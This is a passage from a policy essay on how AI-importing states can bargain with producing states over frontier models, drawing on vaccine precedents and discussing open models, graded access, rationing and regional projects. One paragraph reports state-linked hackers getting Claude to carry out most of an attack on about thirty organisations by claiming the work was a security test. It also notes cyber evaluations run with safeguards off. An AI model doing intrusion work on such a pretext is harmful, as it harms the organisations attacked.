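Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples worked because companies needed them and could not get a substitute in time. AI importers hold few things that AI companies both need and cannot replace in time.

A single state can withhold electricity and building land, but a cloud company can build elsewhere or move its chips out.

Minerals give a few states bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt. Acting alone, it banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled during the year. Most cobalt goes into batteries, however, so a shortage hurts carmakers more than AI companies. Rare earths and gallium matter more to chipmakers, but their dominant supplier is China, which itself produces frontier AI. Data centres use a lot of copper,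 but Chile, Peru and the Congo would have to act together to control even half of the world's mine output.

Mineral exporters have so far bargained for things other than AI. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, most of them Chinese, built smelters there. The Congo sought investment and an end to its conflict with Rwanda when it signed a minerals partnership with Washington in December 2025. A government that uses its leverage to get smelters or security has less left to bargain for AI.

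In AI, the closest equivalent to a virus sample is data. Developers have already collected most of what is on the public internet, so a state can withhold only what it has never published, such as health records, court archives or recordings of minor languages. One state can do this alone if the data are unique to it, but Swahili and Arabic are spoken in many countries, so several governments would have to agree to withhold data in those languages. Iceland traded data for benefits in 2023, when volunteers helped OpenAI improve GPT-4's Icelandic. The country got a better product in its own language but no control over the model. As with virus samples, a government has to settle the terms before it hands over the data.

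No government can hold back its skilled people for long. International law recognises a person's right to leave their country, and a state that used force to keep its engineers would lose their goodwill and probably their best work. Workers who label data for AI companies are easier to replace than engineers. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform that paid Kenyans to do such work, withdrew from the country at short notice.

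Love recommends using access to customers as leverage in medicines. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use it to negotiate for poorer countries as well as itself. India and the European Union can each act alone, but smaller markets would have to set common conditions and keep to them. Each government would be strongly tempted to drop the conditions, since the first to do so gets the service first.

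Producing states also want importing states to consent to their rules, and individual states can give some of this consent on their own. Malaysia, which Washington suspected of letting chips through to China, began in July 2025 to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Washington still put Malaysia under its new licensing rule in November 2026. A government that makes this kind of concession should first get a written commitment to what it will receive in return.

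Other rules work only if many states join. A ban on running a dangerous model achieves little if a company can rent computers in a country that has not joined. Each state's refusal therefore matters, much as a gap in flu surveillance does, and a group that stayed out could undermine the whole scheme. A state can withdraw its consent, but it cannot take back data or samples it has shared. This makes consent the most promising asset for poor countries that lack minerals or large markets. It gives them leverage only if producing states want common rules, and the United States has so far shown little interest in them.

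### What diplomacy had produced by December 2026

Governments have held many meetings on AI, but none has produced a counterpart to the flu contracts. The table covers the main initiatives.

| Initiative | Who is in it | What it provides for | Duty to share models or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Meetings on non-military AI, with Geneva (2026) and New York (2027) as the first hosts | None |
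| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Addressed to all states | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | None |
| Paris AI summit declaration, February 2025 | About 60 states, without the United States and Britain | Open and inclusive AI | None |
| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 states, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI resources, partly through a voluntary charter | None that binds |
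| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in July 2025, with a base in Shanghai | Cooperation on AI, with help for developing countries | None in the proposal |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, including India and the EU | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other AI inputs | None in its founding declaration |

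Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for rules on risk rather than a division of benefits (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Importing states could try to link the two by offering to support oversight in return for access. Dennis and colleagues suggested the UN dialogue as a possible place for such talks. Unlike most of the other groups, it includes every importing state, but it cannot make a company or a government give up anything.

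OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call alongside France and Canada, so it includes some of the right parties, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and there are no deadlines. Importing states gain a little from shared alerts, because a hospital can stop using a faulty model sooner.

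China presents its proposed organisation as a way to spread AI to developing countries, and "shared benefits" is one of the principles of its earlier Global AI Governance Initiative. China's actual contribution has been the open-weight models its companies publish, which importing states can use without joining any organisation.

Members of Pax Silica hope that helping to secure American supply chains will earn them better treatment, though the EU still had restricted access to the strongest models when it joined.

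Governments and donors have promised some money. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 American partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. That is less than Anthropic spent on computing in one day in the third quarter of 2026. At the Paris summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million. It is more useful than its size suggests because it supports open data and tools that an importing state can keep. But it does not provide frontier models.

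An AI equivalent of the flu contracts would require developers to reserve part of their computing for importing states. A tenth of Anthropic's spending on computing in that quarter would be about $1 billion, or $4 billion over a year, roughly twice Gavi's annual budget. Vaccine makers accepted a similar share because they needed the viruses, but Anthropic and its competitors already have most of the data they need, and they can sell every hour of computing to someone else.

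## Four ways power could be divided between producing and importing states

An HIV tablet works just as well if patients in the next country have a better one. A neighbour's better vaccine even helps, because fewer people there will carry the disease across the border. But a bank becomes less safe when hackers get a stronger model, even if nothing inside the bank has changed. The more an importing state's needs resemble the bank's, the more power its suppliers have over it.

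### Where it matters to have the best model

In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, telling the model that the work was a security test. Anthropic said the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work and that a few break-ins succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence. They acknowledge that the account comes from a single company and that nobody has independently verified the attackers' success.

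A lead of a few months already makes a difference in such attacks. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested several models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. The open-weight Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models, run with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5 steps and succeeded six or seven times in ten.

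Leicht extends the argument to business, where firms compete for the same customers, and concludes that a country needs the best AI, not just good AI. A software exporter in Manila can lose orders because a competitor in Texas has a newer model, even if its own model is improving too. It is less clear whether the argument holds in war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that being one step ahead would give a country a decisive advantage, because it might need a much larger lead and well-funded rivals could steal the model weights. For many importing states, the most likely military rival is another importing state, so the outcome may depend on which one a producing state favours.

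Much of what a government does doesn't depend on outperforming other states. A pupil learning fractions, for example, loses nothing when pupils elsewhere get a better tutor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when a developer's lead lasts. It compares two developers whose usable computing power grows every year as chips and methods improve. One also increases its spending each year, so its computing power is multiplied by *b* each year, while the other's is multiplied by a smaller factor *a*. If both start with computing power *C₀*, and *P(C)* is the performance that computing power *C* provides, the faster-growing developer's lead in performance after *t* years is *P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)*.

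Where performance has a ceiling, this lead shrinks towards zero as both developers approach it. An exercise in fractions has a ceiling, for example, because an answer can't be better than correct. The length of a programming job that a model can finish alone has no ceiling, and in such cases the lead generally lasts unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is itself very slow.

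Some services approach a limit by one measure but can keep improving by another. Suppose a clinic's model answers 98 per cent of questions correctly and a newer one answers 99 per cent. The newer model makes half as many mistakes, so a health worker who asks 12,500 questions a year would get 125 wrong answers instead of 250. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about ninety times as much computing power in training, so the richest developers could keep this lead for a long time. A clinic therefore loses something by using an older model, but it gains more by moving from no model to a good one, and its answers do not get worse when a foreign hospital uses a better model.

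Even cyber defence depends only partly on who has the better model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first don't require frontier AI, though they call an older model "a floor, not parity". Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022, before AI could do much of the work of an attack. The AI-run attacks reported so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A poor state would probably get more protection from fixing those weaknesses than from a better model.

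### What six months' delay costs

The cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. A country limited to models at least six months old therefore pays what everyone else paid six months ago, about 3.6 times the current cost (13 raised to the power of the delay in years, here one half). Its security teams can also run fewer than a third as many searches for flaws as attackers who have the same budget and the newest models.

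The yearly rate is uncertain, and progress may be speeding up. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic and published its results in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a customer six months behind lacks as much progress as one a year behind did before.

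The next table shows how many times as much a delayed country pays for the same test score. The 5-fold rate is the low end of the estimate in *The Price of Progress*. The last column assumes that if progress doubled in speed, prices would also fall twice as fast, but METR did not measure whether they would.

| Delay | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold every six months |
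|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 8 months | 2.9 | 5.5 | 31 |
| 12 months | 5 | 13 | 169 |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate on an index of many tests is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other models. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

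The sums also leave out the age of the ability, which matters because prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears. At the rates Roodman and Bye found, a six-month delay multiplies the cost by about 8.7 for a brand-new ability and 2.2 for a two-year-old one. Help with schoolwork is an older ability, so an importing state that wants it faces the smaller increase. If only the newest model has an ability, a country without that model can't buy it at any price.

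The cost of reaching a given test score is also only part of the cost of real work. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that the cost of making the work trustworthy, through repeated attempts, checks and a person's approval, falls much more slowly. If so, delay does less harm than the table implies. Some governments take two years to buy software, so getting a model six months late may make no difference to them.

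A follower's delay in months can stay almost constant while the gap in ability grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that improves through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning what the leader has found. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month on some scale, the follower gains 4 through its own research, and it closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 60 points, which is six months of the leader's progress. If the leader's speed doubles and the follower's own research doesn't speed up, the gap grows to 160 points, but the delay rises only to eight months. Open models could therefore be falling further behind in ability even while their measured delay stays between three and eight months.

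### Open models stay months behind and spread widely

If developers keep publishing weights soon after comparable closed models appear, importing states will have many suppliers and copies that nobody can withdraw. For that to happen, developers must find money for training, Beijing must leave publication out of its final controls, and importing states must be able to get chips.

A lead in money and computing power does not guarantee a lasting lead in ability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and almost twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024, yet did not have a durable lead. Those figures are old, but the leading open models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind in December 2026.

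Before 2005, India's generic drug industry gave buyers an alternative to firms that the originators controlled. Importing states would gain the same kind of power over sellers of ordinary AI services, because they could switch suppliers. ORF Middle East judged in May 2026 that Chinese open models were already sufficient for most business work, and put the price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a seventh of Claude Opus 4.7's. Producing governments would lose most of their power to threaten users such as school systems, but would keep power over those who need the best model, such as cyber defenders. Chinese companies would gain influence as other countries built on their models, though the companies could withhold only future models.

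The American government could interfere too. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials. ORF Middle East expects countries that rely on Chinese models to face the same kind of American scrutiny as buyers of Huawei's telephone equipment did. Governments can delay the spread of software but have struggled to stop it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software.

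### Access graded by alliance

In a graded system, the producing state decides which countries get the strongest models, how soon and on what terms. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will allow broad sales of weaker models while close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia bargain for better ones. Other countries might get versions with fewer tools and closer monitoring, and less notice before losing access.

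Access to frontier AI could resemble arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its best equipment and sold allies a more restricted version. A fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, but the supplier of a hosted model can weaken it at any time. The buyer might not notice, since the model would still give answers. A government can check for this by running the same set of private tests every month.

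Medicines offer only a partial precedent. Gilead also restricts generic lenacapavir to a list of 120 countries, but it chose them mostly by what each could pay, and all of them get the same drug. America's early loans of COVID-19 vaccine to Mexico and Canada are a closer precedent, because relations with Washington affected which countries received doses first.

Producing states would gain power over allies as well as rivals. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Allies would gain power over countries in lower tiers, especially in a conflict between two importing states. The system would work only if the best American model were far enough ahead of the best alternative that countries would make concessions to get it.

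Chicago Policy Review expects that overly broad or unpredictable restrictions will push allies to build their own AI systems or move closer to China. Woodward and Rogoyski find support for this in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou).

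The GPS case shows that fear of losing a service can be enough to drive allies away. But a navigation satellite works for many years, while a model falls behind within months, so replacing American AI would take constant spending. More importing states would probably switch to existing Chinese models than build their own. There is little evidence that the June 2026 order caused such a move. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models' share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose from under 2 per cent in October 2024 to over 45 per cent by April 2026. Most of the shift therefore came before the order, and price probably explains more of it than politics. Chicago Policy Review warns Europeans that dependence on China would be deeper and harder to contest than dependence on the United States.

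Restrictions may also fail to protect the countries they leave out. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long others take to find a substitute when a developer withholds a powerful model. In the main example, well-funded attackers take 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance. These figures are based on assumed rates, not measurements. Commey also warns that publishing the model would help less skilled attackers, who would otherwise have nothing. Withholding it could still delay a health ministry in a lower tier longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

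### The best models stay at home

In one possible division, producing states supply home customers first and foreigners get what is left, as happened with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. This would require a government willing to favor home customers, and either a continuing shortage of chips or a lasting fear of misuse.

Leicht describes how rationing might work. National security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, mostly American, and then companies that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would wait, and by the time a model was open to all, its successor would have entered the same queue. Leicht also expects a future American government to use this power in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

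The producing state would then have power over every importing state, including its allies, and its businesses would have an advantage over foreign competitors. Ordinary public services would suffer less, because older models would still be available. Since demand for AI has no clear limit, rationing might last much longer than the vaccine shortage did.

American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, and Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes a long withdrawal unattractive to them. The June order shows that a government can override these commercial interests, at least for some weeks.

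Scarcity has already influenced one official decision. ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and the availability of computing power. A minister in Singapore, which had no direct access, told parliament in May not to assume early access to every frontier model. But by July, according to Axios, Anthropic and the American government were going ahead with access for 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which looks more like grading access by alliance than rationing it at home.

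### Regional groups produce their own

A group of importing states could pool their money, train their own models and require their public services to use them. They would need a long-term budget, a reliable supply of chips and an agreement on who runs the computers. The closest pharmaceutical precedent is Africa's attempt to make its own vaccines, in which manufacturers have gained know-how faster than they have found customers.

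Most groups cannot afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the size frontier developers now use, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about five megawatts. Matching an older model's ability is much cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months. A group that accepts being a year or two behind could afford to train its own models, but it would have to explain to its members why they shouldn't download better ones.

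Members of a regional project would gain power over foreign sellers of ordinary services, but chip suppliers would keep their power over the members. The country hosting the data centre could also cut off the other members, as India did with vaccines. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects which found that about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A regional project could therefore still depend on the United States.

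### Which signs were present in December 2026

The four futures can overlap. A country might use open models in its schools and accept graded access for its cyber defence. A ministry could check the signs below without inside information.

| Future | Sign | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models spread | The best open models are no more than eight months behind | Present |
| Open models spread | Chinese developers keep publishing after Beijing's new controls take effect | Too early to tell, because the controls are not final |
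| Open models spread | Independent hosts undercut a developer's price for its newest open model | Mostly absent for Kimi K3 just after its release |
| Graded by alliance | Governments negotiate access to the strongest models | Present, including talks between the EU and Anthropic in July |
| Graded by alliance | Developers collect users' nationality | Present in Anthropic's privacy policy |
| Graded by alliance | Some countries officially get weaker versions of the same model | Absent |
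| Rationed at home | Home customers get new models first | Present for GPT-5.6 in the summer, absent for Fable 5.2 in November |
| Rationed at home | Home buyers have a legal right to be served first | Present for some chips, absent for AI services |
| Regional production | Several governments commit to buying a shared service for years | Absent |
| Regional production | A jointly trained model matches the best free one in independent tests | Absent |

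The strongest signs were therefore of open models spreading and of access being graded by alliance. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. That makes both grading and rationing access easier. A ministry should treat an official country list, or a model that scores lower on tests abroad than at home, as a stronger warning.

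### A low-income state without large data centres

The country in the earlier school example has five million pupils, public spending of $50 a year on each, and no data centre larger than a server room.

If open models keep spreading, the country can buy answers from hosts in several countries and switch when one raises its price. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A district hospital could run one on a single computer. The largest models are harder to run. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, which would cost two or three million dollars. The state might pay that to handle its tax and health records, but those chips could not serve five million pupils. Even if the state can't run K3 now, it should keep a copy of the weights, which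 fit on an ordinary external disk.

Under graded access, the country would probably be in the lowest tier. It could still buy cheap models for schools, but its central bank might face attackers with better ones. A producing state could offer a higher tier in return for minerals or a promise not to use Chinese models. The promise would be a large sacrifice, because the country would give up models it can keep in exchange for a service someone else can withdraw. The country would do better to ask for early fixes to the software its banks and hospitals use, because those would keep working even if relations worsened.

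If producing states keep their best models at home, schools would lose little. The cheap model in the earlier example cost $1.60 per pupil and offered abilities first available nearly two years before. Prices for abilities of that age fall more slowly, and at that rate a six-month delay would raise the cost to about $3.50 per pupil, adding about $9 million a year in total. Losing all foreign services would be far more serious, because the country has no large machines of its own. It could guard against that by paying for reserved computing time in another importing state and practising the switch once a year.

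The country would pay more for security if it joined a regional group. Answering all its pupils' questions on rented chips would cost about $41 million a year, or $8 a pupil, at the rates used earlier for a national service. That is five times the price of the cheap closed model and a sixth of what the state spends on each child. The country should therefore join only if richer members subsidise it, or if it can share the machines with users who need them outside school hours. It could contribute speech and text in its own languages, and should keep the right to use that data elsewhere.

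### A middle-income state with spare energy

Suppose a country has 100 megawatts of unused hydropower. A data centre of that size would hold about 70,000 H200 chips and, at Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, cost almost $4 billion. The government almost certainly needs a foreign company to build it, so it has to decide what to ask for in return.

If open models spread, the government does not need to pay for a promise of access to closed ones. It can sell its electricity at a good price and ask for a tenth of the chips. That would be enough to run about 110 copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, and the government could choose the models itself. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes sovereignty as a continuum. This arrangement would fall partway along it, because the state would control its data and some of its computing but import the models.

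Under graded access, the same power station could help the country secure a higher tier. Chicago Policy Review suggests three questions for negotiations over access: what decides a country's tier, when the producing state may restrict access, and what protection the country has against a sudden withdrawal. Leicht adds that importing states should improve security at their data centres, since American companies will hesitate to install model weights where someone could steal them. The government should expect demands about its Chinese suppliers, and should decide what it wants in return for meeting them before it signs. Its leverage will also shrink if American power supplies catch up with demand.

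If the producing state rationed AI by serving its own customers first, a data centre in the importing country could be used for customers in Ohio while local hospitals waited. Something similar happened with COVID-19 vaccines, when Johnson & Johnson sent Europe doses that Aspen had bottled in South Africa. A contract that promises only "access" would not prevent this. The importing government needs a reserved share of the data centre's machines, and staff who can load an open model at short notice. That notice could be as short as it was in June, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with its order.

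In a regional group, the country would be the natural host, and its neighbours would depend on it. They could reasonably demand copies of the weights, a say in who gets computing time during a shortage, and a second site in another member state. The host would have good reason to agree, because neighbours that remember the vaccine halt of 2021 may otherwise keep buying from an American company.
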